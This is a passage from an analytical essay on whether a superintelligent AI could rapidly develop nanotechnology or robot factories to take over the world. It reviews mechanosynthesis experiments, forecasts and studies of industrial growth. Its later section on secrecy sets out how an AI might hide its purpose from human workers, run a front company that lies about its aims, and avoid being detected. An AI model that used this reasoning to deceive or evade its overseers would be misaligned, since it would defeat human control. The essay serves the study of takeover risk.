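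The group missed its 2023 target by a long way, but it had assumed funding of $1 million to $5 million a year. It estimated that participants contributed time and equipment worth about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010, a total of less than $4 million in ten years. The missed deadline would be much stronger evidence of difficulty if the group had received the money it asked for.

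Almost all of the group's output was theory. titotal found about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, along with book chapters and patent applications, and everything on the group's publication list seemed to be theoretical or computational. In its most ambitious project, finished in 2007, the group analysed 65 reaction sequences and nine tools meant to be enough to make diamond, carbon nanotubes and more of the same tools. titotal saw no obvious problems with the methods in these papers.

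### Placing two carbon atoms

titotal picked one of the papers to show what the work involved. Its aim was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. The proposed tool was a small carbon cage with germanium atoms at two of its corners. The pair of carbon atoms was bonded to those corners, because the researchers hoped that germanium would let go of carbon more easily than another carbon atom would.

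The first half of the operation looks easy. When the tool comes down, the pair bonds to the diamond while still attached to the germanium. This releases about 3 electronvolts (eV), so the bonding doesn't have to be forced. For comparison, breaking an ordinary single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV.

Withdrawing the tool while leaving the carbon on the diamond takes about 5 eV, which the microscope can supply by pulling. But the pull strains the bonds on both sides of the carbon, and tearing the carbon back off the diamond takes less energy, which would undo the step. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away.

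In the simulation mentioned earlier, the germanium tool failed at this step four times out of five, and a version with silicon corners failed every time. The researchers explained the occasional success by noting that the extra barrier was only about 1 eV, while the atoms had 17 eV of internal energy between them. titotal would have asked them where the 17 eV came from. That seems fair, because each vibration has only about 0.026 eV on average at room temperature, so a large total doesn't show how often 1 eV would collect in the right bond.

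The later simulation, in which the germanium tool always succeeded, came from a paper that called this analysis too simple. titotal thought it very unlikely that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but admitted not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force. The doubt is reasonable but not decisive, because the pull supplies energy. The result therefore depends on which bond breaks first, and breaking that bond may not leave the atoms in the lowest-energy arrangement.

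The first paper also found two problems with using many tools together. If two tools touched carbon to carbon, they would fuse. If one tool touched the hydrogen on another, it would pull the hydrogen off and could no longer place its carbon. A factory would therefore have to keep its tools apart.

### Ten months on diamond

The physicist Philip Moriarty, at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team that worked on the project. He had started as a critic. In 2004, he wrote an eight-page letter about Freitas's proposal to make the carbon-placing tool by growing a diamond crystal around a molecule, with the crystal serving as a handle. Moriarty doubted that the crystal would grow into the pyramid shape Freitas needed.

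Richard Jones, who argues for soft machines, discussed the letter in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He thought it exposed the real disagreement. Drexler's followers cared most about whether something was possible in principle, and tended to say that if one reaction didn't work, they would try another. Jones answered that each reaction they had to discard took them further from a machine that could build almost anything.

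Moriarty wrote in *Nanotechnology* in 2005 that nobody had yet carried out even the most basic reaction in *Nanosystems*, mechanically pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface. He added that no experimental programme was trying to develop such reactions, and that one would be worthwhile. In 2008 he was running such a programme, with $3 million over five years from a British research council.

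His team spent ten months on diamond and, for practical reasons, got only a few blurred images. An atomic force microscope scans a surface with a very sharp tip, and the atoms at its end often get knocked out of place. On silicon, researchers can usually repair the tip with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface, which coats it with silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces also take a lot of work to prepare, whereas silicon only needs to be heated to about 1,200°C and cooled.

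After about a year, the team switched to silicon and did much better. It could flip a pair of silicon atoms between two positions by pressing on them with the tip, which makes a mechanical switch. This controlled bonds by force alone, but it didn't add any atoms to the surface. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

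titotal presents the diamond experiments as an example of a practical problem that theorists easily miss. That is fair, but Moriarty himself had called the carbon-placing reaction "practically near-impossible" in 2004, before he joined. If an expert could foresee that diamond would be troublesome, a superintelligence presumably could too, and might have started with silicon. It is less clear that it could have foreseen everything that would go wrong on silicon.

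### The Ottawa experiments

titotal found hardly any mention of diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013 and thought the collaboration had ended. But some of its members had taken the work into a company. A biography of one of them, in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, says that he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 and that the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. It is now called CBN Nano Technologies. The same scientist's blog explains, in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), that the researchers had been filing patent applications instead of submitting journal articles. They posted their first experimental paper in August 2025.

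A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and maps it by measuring a tiny current across the gap. The atoms at the end of the tip affect both the image and any reaction, but researchers rarely know how those atoms are arranged. The Ottawa team instead scatters tall molecules over a silicon surface and moves a flat-ended silicon chip above them. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the chip and can also take atoms from it or add them to it. Because the molecules are all of the same kind, the researchers know the structure of each tip. After using one molecule, they can move the chip over another to check the result.

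Using this method, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues removed chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon in 27 of 28 trials (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025). They set the voltage to zero during the reaction, so only the movement of the chip drove it. Twenty years earlier, Moriarty had listed this reaction as not yet done.

Carbon came next, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). The team started with silicon covered in hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive spot. They brought a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms towards the spot, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time until the carbon bonded to the silicon, then pulled the molecule and the silicon apart. This put the carbon where they wanted it in 184 of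 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They drew an X with nine pairs, and also added a second pair to the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms. The hardest step, which completed two of these chains side by side, worked in 27 of 32 attempts.

The molecule holds its carbon by a bond to germanium, as the Nanofactory Collaboration's simulated tool did, so the researchers also had to ask which bond would break. In calculations on small model molecules, the germanium bond had a strength of 5.20 eV and the new bond to silicon 5.14 eV. If anything, these figures suggest that the carbon should come away with the tool, but in practice it nearly always stayed on the surface.

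Theory helped the team design the tool but could not predict how reliably it would work. The team had chosen germanium because it expected the bond to be fairly weak, and a fuller simulation of the whole movement did leave the carbon on the silicon. But a difference of 0.06 eV is well within the usual error of such calculations, so the researchers had to do the experiment to learn whether the tool would work half the time or nearly always.

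Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that on silicon without the hydrogen covering, the same tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom. They then replaced the germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which strengthens the bond, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool pulled out silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin (−269°C) and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196°C). They used it to remove about ten atoms in an L shape. When one attempt left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they saw it and removed it.

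Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in cryonics, argues that these results give Drexler substantial support against Richard Smalley. That seems right for the reactions the team tested. The tools were neither too fat to reach a chosen atom nor too sticky to release their cargo. They also worked in a vacuum without anything like an enzyme, which Smalley had thought controlled chemistry would need.

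The results are still a long way from a machine. Making the two side-by-side chains takes four successful transfers in a row, which would happen about 70 per cent of the time at the reported rates. At 93 per cent a step, a run of 100 successful transfers would happen about once in 1,400 attempts. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate of 3 per cent. Building the arm in *Nanosystems*, which has 4 million atoms, would need a failure rate closer to one in a million unless errors could be corrected. Placing that many atoms two at a time, at one transfer a minute, would take almost four years.

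Each tool molecule also works only once, and the team hasn't made a moving part or used one tool to build another. The team did all the work in a very high vacuum at extremely low temperatures. The three papers are preprints by the company's own staff, some of the data are not public, and the company has filed patents on the work. *Mechanosynthesis* lists independent replication among the work still to be done.

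Even so, the experiments make part of titotal's account out of date. It said that "depositing one measly dimer on a surface turned out to be too hard", but depositing a dimer (a pair of atoms) is no longer too hard on silicon. The company has reached something like the first of the Nanofactory Collaboration's four stages, though on an easier material, and has made a small start on the second.

### DNA and molecular machines

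Researchers who work with soft molecules have got much further in building large structures. In 2006, Paul Rothemund at the California Institute of Technology showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape by mixing it with about 200 short strands that pin it in place. The shapes were about 100 nanometres across, and billions of them formed in one drop of liquid. Others have since made boxes, tubes and hinges. In 2018, researchers used a DNA tube to carry a clotting enzyme to tumours in mice, and the enzyme slowed the tumours' growth. MNT Weekly Delta (2026), an automated newsletter, reports new rules for folding DNA faster and with fewer failures.

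DNA structures have even copied themselves, in a limited sense. In 2017, a group at New York University made small DNA rafts that served as templates for pairing up other rafts. The number of copies roughly doubled with each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, and 24 cycles produced more than seven million. But the group supplied the ready-made rafts and controlled every cycle, whereas a replicator that took its raw materials from air would have to make its own parts.

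Chemists have also built machines from smaller molecules, and three chemists shared a Nobel prize for this in 2016. One British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it to a new position and releases it when the researchers change the acidity of the solution. Another machine joined amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, but took hours to add each one. titotal also mentions the "nanocars" that researchers have raced across a surface, which would take about eight years to cross the width of a finger.

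DNA structures assemble themselves in enormous numbers, but they are soft, and researchers can't use DNA to build a stiff solid bond by bond. The Ottawa team can choose which bond to make, but it makes bonds one at a time, using a large microscope. The first-stage machines in Yudkowsky's scenario would need to combine self-assembly in large numbers with control over each bond, using proteins that make bonds as precisely as the microscope does.

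titotal doubts that proteins would help. A tool on a wobbly biological machine would have the same trouble releasing its cargo as one on a microscope, and would be harder to aim. The best answer is that proteins can supply trillions of tools at once, so many of them could fail. That would help if the product were simple enough to sort the good copies from the bad. It would help much less with a machine that needs thousands of steps to go right.

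### The forecasts

People who expected molecular nanotechnology soon have a poor record:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, as Yudkowsky reported it | 1995 | Around 2015 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2010 at the latest | Wrong |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | Around 2010 | First three stages by 2023, commercial nanofactories by 2030 | First part wrong |
| Ben Snodin | 2022 | 1–2% chance by 2040 without transformative AI | Open |
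| titotal | 2023 | At least 60 years at the current rate of research, if ever | Open |

Snodin studied nanotechnology as a possible priority for the effective altruism movement. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

In their early forecasts, Drexler and Yudkowsky both greatly underestimated how long it would take to build the first machine, though they had calculations suggesting that the finished machines would work. Yudkowsky's lower-bound scenario still depends on a short path from design to construction, although he now expects a superintelligence to do the work. His record is a reason to distrust his judgment of how long that path is, but it is weak evidence about how quickly a superintelligence could follow it.

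titotal's figure has a different weakness, because it assumes a constant rate of research. titotal also believed that the field had stopped, when a company was in fact working on it. The Ottawa results are a reason to shorten the estimate somewhat, since the field now has a method that works and can be repeated. They don't bring a nanofactory within sight, and the forecasts of Snodin and titotal could both still turn out to be right.

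### Does slow human progress tell us anything about a superintelligence?

Defenders mainly reply that this history shows the limits of human researchers, not of superintelligences. The commenter who gave a million superintelligences a 50 per cent chance of building a powerful nanofactory readily agreed that Drexler and the young Yudkowsky had been wrong about human science. The commenter then asked titotal to imagine applying the same reasoning in 1600, when cars, aircraft and films would all have looked impossible because nobody could build them. They became possible once people could do vastly more research.

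titotal answered that anyone who said in 1600 that flying machines were at least 100 years away would have been right. For every idea that changed the world, titotal added, a hundred others proved too expensive or didn't work, and even the successful ones began badly and took a long time to improve. The commenter replied that someone who judged by the pace of progress in 1600 would have said 5,000 years, not 100. World output took about 600 years to double then and takes about 20 now, so a century of progress in 1600 is more like three years today. titotal thought this a better argument, but said it didn't apply to someone who would never confidently forecast 5,000 years ahead.

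The commenter is right that we can't simply extend the human pace into a world with superintelligence, though titotal didn't really do so, since the 60-year figure was explicitly for the current rate. They disagree about how much the human record should lower the odds. We can estimate this by assuming, as in their earlier exchange, that the job might need anything from one to a trillion times as much research as people have done, with each power of ten equally likely.

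The slow progress so far is weak evidence about what superintelligences could achieve if thinking is what limits research, as the defenders say, but much stronger evidence if experiments are the limit. Suppose it shows that molecular assembly needs at least 100 times as much research as people have done. If superintelligences could do a million times as much, their chance of success falls from 50 per cent to 40. If experiments are the limit and they could run only ten times as many as people have, their chance falls from about 8 per cent to zero. If they also learned 1,000 times as much from each experiment, it would fall from 33 per cent to 20.

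Much of the delay was experimental. Moriarty's team lost its ten months to damaged tips and poor surfaces, and the Ottawa company had to develop a new kind of microscopy before it could place any carbon. But part of the delay had nothing to do with difficulty. The Nanofactory Collaboration was tiny and poorly funded, and a serious effort may quickly solve a problem that only a few people have worked on part-time. A superintelligence might also have realized much sooner that turning the microscope round would help.

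Yudkowsky also replies that his scenario doesn't need diamond. In the comments on titotal's post, he said he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble a diamond lattice mechanically. This makes the failure on diamond less relevant to his argument, but it also means he can't rely on the detailed designs in *Nanosystems*, which are mostly for diamond-like parts. Nobody has built the covalently bonded bacteria either.

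The Ottawa company published its results on hydrogen, carbon and silicon within about six months of one another, after many years of preparation. The experiments may have taken longer than the publication dates suggest, but the later ones clearly reused the apparatus and molecules from the first. A superintelligence that took over such a laboratory could start from its existing work and might improve on it quickly. One that could only send emails would first have to get somebody to build the microscope, cool it with liquid helium and make the tool molecules.

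## How quickly could an AI gain laboratories, factories and robots?

An AI that has worked out what to build still needs people or machines to build it. titotal thinks people in a laboratory would work too slowly to produce a nanofactory within a few years. An automated laboratory could replace them, but people would have to build it first, and titotal expects that to take more than a few years too.

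The commenter who gave a million superintelligences a 50 per cent chance of building a powerful nanofactory disagreed with both points. The commenter argued that people wouldn't set the pace, because the AIs would do the thinking and use people only for physical work. An automated laboratory, in the commenter's view, might take less than a year to build, and at most a few years. But the commenter assumed the AIs had an obedient nation working for them, which is much more help than Yudkowsky's AI gets from a courier and a stranger with a beaker.

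### Hands for hire

How much an AI could speed up a laboratory depends on how its staff spend their time. Suppose they spend eight years of a ten-year project choosing experiments, interpreting results and working out what went wrong. An AI that did all of that instantly would finish the project in two years. If the thinking took only two of the ten years, the AI would still need eight. titotal stresses the physical work of ordering parts, waiting for them, preparing samples and maintaining equipment. Such tasks took up much of the time Moriarty's team spent on diamond.

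An AI with money could hire more laboratories more easily than it could get faster ones. Suppose it takes a week to make, deliver and test a new protein. An AI that hired a hundred laboratories could test a hundred times as many designs, but it would still get only about 50 rounds of results a year. This limit matters most if the AI can't discover each problem until it has solved the previous one. Yudkowsky originally guessed that the whole process would take a week, which allows only two rounds at the 72-hour turnaround he cited.

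Automated laboratories already exist, so the AI might not have to build one. Emerald Cloud Lab, a Californian company, rents out instruments that customers control over the internet. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. People still handled the materials, but GPT-5 designed about 36,000 different reactions, used the results to choose what to try next, and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40 per cent.

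That was an improvement to a known process, and success could be measured with a single number. Something new is harder to judge. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists reviewed the data and argued that it had discovered none, partly because its software had misinterpreted the measurements. A superintelligence would presumably interpret them better. But automated laboratories like this one mostly move liquids and powders, so they couldn't do work like the Ottawa team's.

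In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of how well AI can guide untrained people, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in biology. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without AI. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI doubled or halved the success rate. It does count against the idea that the models of 2025 could turn almost anyone into a competent technician. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which could also hire trained technicians.

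So the commenter has a good answer to titotal's claim that an AI relying on human hands would be limited to a human pace, at least for work where thinking takes up most of the time. If the chemistry is tractable, it seems possible for a superintelligence with plenty of willing help to finish the laboratory work in a year or two. Finishing in a week seems possible only if the first or second design works.

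### Why the doubling time matters

Once the AI had a working replicator, its doubling time would determine how soon there were enough copies to matter. A picogram is about the weight of a bacterium. Growing from a picogram to a tonne means multiplying by 10¹⁸, which takes about 60 doublings:

| Doubling time | Time to grow from a picogram to a tonne |
|---|---|
| One hour | 2.5 days |
| One day | 2 months |
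| One week | 1 year 2 months |
| One month | 5 years |
| One year | 60 years |

Nanotechnology is important to the scenario largely because it promises a very short doubling time. Ordinary industry has a large head start on a single microscopic machine, but its output would take much longer to double. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Yearly output would need only 16 doublings to reach a billion, but at one doubling a year that would take 16 years. A replicator that doubled every hour would go from a picogram to a tonne in about 60 hours.

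The promised speed applies only after the first replicator works. If the laboratory stage takes two years, the whole plan takes two years and a few days. Cutting the doubling time from an hour to half an hour would save about 30 hours, whereas one failed prototype could add weeks. Whether people would have time to respond therefore depends more on the laboratory stage than on the replicator's growth rate.

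Doubling times vary widely among living things. In 80,000 Hours' 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the host, Rob Wiblin, says that cyanobacteria can double in less than a day and some very small plants in a couple of days, while insects might take a week. He puts human population growth at about 4 per cent a year at best, which means doubling in about 18 years. Wiblin suggests that complicated things copy themselves more slowly, so an industry that makes everything from steel to computer chips might need years to double.

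Shulman, whose earlier work led to Davidson's research on takeoff speeds, agrees that the pattern is real. He attributes much of it to the difficulty of finding food and, in people, to the years they spend learning. With unlimited feed, a farmed chicken grows bigger in six weeks than an adult wild one. An AI has to learn a skill only once and can then copy it to every new machine. The interview's introduction suggests that a machine economy could copy itself every few months, and possibly faster.

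The chicken example is less helpful than it looks, because chickens grow quickly only with farms, feed mills and lorries, which don't copy themselves in six weeks. A machine economy would have to copy all its equivalents of these. Shulman's point about learning is stronger, because training skilled workers is one of the slowest parts of industrial growth today.

### From directed workers to robot factories

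In *The industrial explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how an AI-run industry might grow. At first, AI would direct human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work, and robot factories using today's technology could copy themselves about once a year. Nanotechnology would arrive only after that. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI skips the earlier stages and uses existing laboratories to develop nanotechnology.

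Shulman had described the first stage on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He imagined an untrained worker wearing a smartphone on a headset, through which an AI watches the work and explains each movement. He argued that even in a modern factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, which an AI could do for them. Office workers who had lost their jobs could also do this physical work. If workers everywhere became as productive as those in rich countries, he thought, output per worker might rise fivefold or tenfold.

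Shulman added that this ignores the time needed to build new tools for those workers, but building the tools may take longest. A brilliantly directed welder still needs a welding machine, steel and electricity. Making ten times as much also takes roughly ten times the materials, unless AI finds ways to use far less. Better direction could get more out of existing equipment quite quickly, and many factories stand idle at night. But a factory that already runs two eight-hour shifts can gain only 50 per cent by adding a third.

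The next stage needs a great many robots. Todd estimated in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) that converted car factories might produce about a billion a year, perhaps within five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If the factories could make half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million a year. Without the car factories, he noted, it would take 17 years of annual doubling to get from 10,000 robots to a billion. He guessed that a superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than has been possible historically.

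Todd's calculation relies on robots being similar enough to cars. A reader objected that factories rarely limit production, because the hard part is keeping thousands of materials and components flowing from layers of suppliers. The reader also thought robots had more in common with surgical robots and chipmaking equipment, which workers still assemble largely by hand, than with cars, and guessed that getting from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

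Denain and Rivière checked this component by component. Cameras, batteries and bearings wouldn't be a problem, since manufacturers already make them in enormous numbers. The tightest constraint is precision reducers, sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers took the entire world supply, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year. The car industry handles enough metal for a billion robots, but making a billion a year would take 2,000 times the current supply of reducers.

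Reducers can be mass-produced. They don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese firms are already expanding production. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. Building new factories would take six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries, though Western firms could convert a car plant in six to ten months.

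Wartime records suggest a similar pace. American production of fighter planes multiplied by about 2.8 a year during the Second World War. At that rate, production of humanoid robots would take nearly 11 years to grow from 16,000 to a billion. Output has recently grown faster, doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it starts from very small numbers and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

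These forecasts assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, and that robots don't help build more robots. A superintelligence could therefore expand faster than forecast, perhaps by a lot. The forecasts also assume that a lack of money won't slow the expansion, which fits a worldwide investment boom better than an AI that has to raise money without explaining what the money is for.

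Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, gave a much faster forecast in a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*. He guessed that the world would be producing a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, provided that the superintelligence directed the whole process and governments waived the usual rules. To get there from 16,000 a year, output would have to double about every three weeks. If a factory takes six months to build, only two generations of factories could be built in that time, so almost all the growth would have to come from converting existing plants. The makers of reducers and other parts would have to expand just as quickly. A superintelligence might design a robot that needs fewer precision parts, but one year still looks very short.

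Robots also wear out. One of Todd's readers estimated that a car driven for 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and would probably go through two engines and three transmissions. Repairs might cost more than twice as much as the car. Todd had allowed for annual maintenance at a third of a robot's purchase price, or about its full price over a three-year life. Robots would still be cheaper than people if repairs cost more, but more of the growing robot workforce would be needed for maintenance.

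Reliability is already a problem for buyers of humanoid robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* notes that a factory with 99 per cent reliability stops for about five hours a month. Stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, and even at $10,000 a minute, five hours would cost $3 million. Many customers want 99.99 per cent. Agility, which makes humanoids, claims to have reached this in specific jobs, but not with a robot that does many kinds of work.

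Some researchers think that better AI would solve much of this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand its own machinery if every person died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years.

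Cotra believes that robots are held back mainly by their brains, as self-driving cars were. Lee thinks their bodies are also a serious problem, because human hands have excellent touch and a human body can work for decades while repairing itself. He also points to the sidewalk delivery robots he saw at George Mason University, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later still hadn't. That shows how slowly a modest business can grow, but demand for a robot that could do most physical jobs would be far greater. Higher demand is a weaker answer to Lee's doubts about repairs.

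Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need while robots were still imperfect. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people with cameras and earpieces might be enough to do the odd jobs that millions of robots couldn't. Lee thinks it would take many more, because those jobs are all over the world. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work in a Chilean mine, but somebody would have to be there to do the rest.

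### How fast could industry copy itself?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) tries to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow with no new technology beyond the robots and AI that replace workers. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, making machinery takes steel, and making steel takes ore, electricity and more machinery.

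Suppose that in a single industry, $100 worth of machines and buildings produces $61 worth of new ones each year, after paying for materials and replacing whatever wears out. If all of the new ones are used for further production, the stock grows as e^(0.61*t*), where *t* is in years, and doubles in 1.1 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.61). Binder does this calculation for about 400 industries at once and finds the mix that lets the whole economy grow fastest.

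The full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) then adds the costs and delays one at a time. If factories run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, the results are:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.9 |
| Poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels | 1.0 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.2 |
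| Some output set aside for people to consume | 2.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on how quickly the economy could double. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. But the economy wouldn't double in six weeks, because most of what it needs is buildings, machine tools and metal, and those take longer to reproduce. Even if robots and computers cost nothing, the doubling time would fall by less than a month.

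In 2023, Shulman used a similar payback calculation to estimate that a factory robot would pay for itself in "some months". Payback time is a good measure of how eager investors would be, but a much weaker measure of how quickly factories could make more factories, since it depends on human wages, which would fall as robots became common.

Binder's annual doubling describes an economy already reorganised for growth. Today's economy produces plenty of restaurant meals and insurance policies but few machine tools, so he expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time after AI can do all human work. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. These estimates are hard to reconcile with Forethought's tenfold increase in a few years, which needs more than three doublings before robots have replaced most workers. The two differ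 partly because Binder assumes technology stays fixed, while Forethought expects AI to make workers much more productive. In the early years, Binder's slower figure seems safer for anything that needs a lot of new equipment.

Energy could also slow the later stages. Building enough machinery for an economy four times the present size would largely use up the world's oil. Binder calculates that an economy running entirely on nuclear power, or on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, would double in about a year and a half. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable electricity, and Binder agreed.

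Other commenters worried that computer chips would hold up growth. Binder sees no reason why they should, because data centres make up only about half a per cent of output in the fast-growing economy he describes. One commenter replied that extra spending might not overcome the long delays in such a complicated industry. The most advanced chips, for example, need machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to make. Input-output tables average over whole industries, so they can't reveal a bottleneck at a single supplier. Binder acknowledged that he might have missed such problems and said he would look into them.

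Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AI companies to have trained their systems on much of this knowledge by then, because that would be very profitable. If people were still around, an AI could also ask them. Lee's example is therefore a stronger argument against an AI killing everyone early than against rapid growth.

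Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder assumes that AI can do all human work and then calculates what the machinery would allow. He makes a good case that the limit is around a year, compared with the decades that economies take now.

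The doubling time might fall much further even without nanotechnology. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years since industry began. Growth sped up about 250-fold in the first transition and 67-fold in the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two past jumps are very little to extrapolate from, but they show that a large speedup would have precedent.

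Smaller machines might be one way for an AI to expand its factories and robots quickly. A commenter on Todd's essay argued that most manufacturing gets faster as machines shrink, and estimated that small robots could copy themselves in five weeks. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* suggested growing machines from living tissue, since fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. All these proposals need technology that nobody has built, and the faster ones are closer to the soft, living machines that critics of diamond-based nanotechnology already favoured.

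Robot factories could also make nanotechnology easier to develop. If experiments are the main constraint, as titotal thinks, thousands of automated laboratories would ease it. An AI that first spent several years building an industrial base would have a much better chance of making a replicator than one that emailed a few orders to protein companies. But the world would have changed enormously by then, so this route would involve a gradual takeoff, at least in industry. Faster software research alone would not change that, since the laboratories would still have to be built.

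### How much would secrecy slow the AI down?

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI has to finish before anyone understands what it is doing. Most of the fast estimates assume instead that people know about the work and support it. Kokotajlo's estimate of a billion robots depends on help from governments, and Binder's depends on investors competing to pay for the factories. Nobody could hide an effort to make 10 million humanoids a year, which by Denain and Rivière's figures would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 construction workers and at least as many people to run the plants.

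A laboratory is much easier to hide than an obedient nation. titotal asked the commenter whether some of the AI's human helpers would tip somebody off, and added that an AI with enough mind control to prevent this would hardly need nanotechnology. The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of people who know. Suppose each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of reporting the project in any year. With 100 people, the chance of the project staying secret for a year would be about 90 per cent. With 1,000 people it would be about 37 per cent, and with 10,000 about 1 in 22,000.

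An AI could hide its purpose from the people it relies on, as in the five-step scenario. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its purpose from most of its more than 100,000 workers. But it had a wartime government to enforce secrecy, and Soviet spies still got in. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov also guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb after noticing that they had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission.

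Keeping workers ignorant of an experiment's purpose slows research. A technician who knows what a sample is supposed to do can notice when it behaves oddly, try a small change and report it the same day. Without that knowledge, the technician just sends back the measurements the AI requested, and if those were the wrong ones, the AI has to place another order and wait. Spreading the work across many companies helps to hide its purpose, but it adds deliveries and makes contamination harder to trace. The AI would therefore struggle to run more experiments while attracting less attention.

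An AI might do better to work openly and lie about the purpose. Many companies have innocent reasons to buy automated laboratories and robots, and an AI could run such a company through human employees. Its factories would then look like ordinary investment, especially during a boom. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt to build nanomachines if they looked. But they would need to know what to look for, which is harder when thousands of firms are doing legitimate work with similar equipment. Even so, the plan would take years and leave records with suppliers, banks and regulators.

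An AI that spent three years on a secret laboratory would also risk being overtaken. Leading companies have usually been only months ahead of their competitors, and they replace their own models even sooner, so several more capable systems would probably appear before the AI finished. Their developers might use them to search for projects like this one, or one of the new systems might have a secret project of its own.

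## Does the danger depend on nanotechnology or a fast takeoff?

Yudkowsky has often said that his argument for AI doom doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and he now says that it doesn't depend on a fast takeoff either. Some of his critics think it depends on both. Many people who worry about AI don't much care whether diamond-like replicators are possible. If building them meant running a secret laboratory for three years, an AI would have good reason to look for an easier plan, and they think it would find one.

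### When a favourite example fails

titotal's post on diamond-like machines set off an argument on LessWrong about how much such a refutation should matter. One reader imagined a passenger, Alice, who warns ten times that her ship's boilers will explode and sink it. An expert in steel explains why the boilers are safe, and Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may be right, the reader wrote, but people who have heard her swap one reason for another should believe her a little less.

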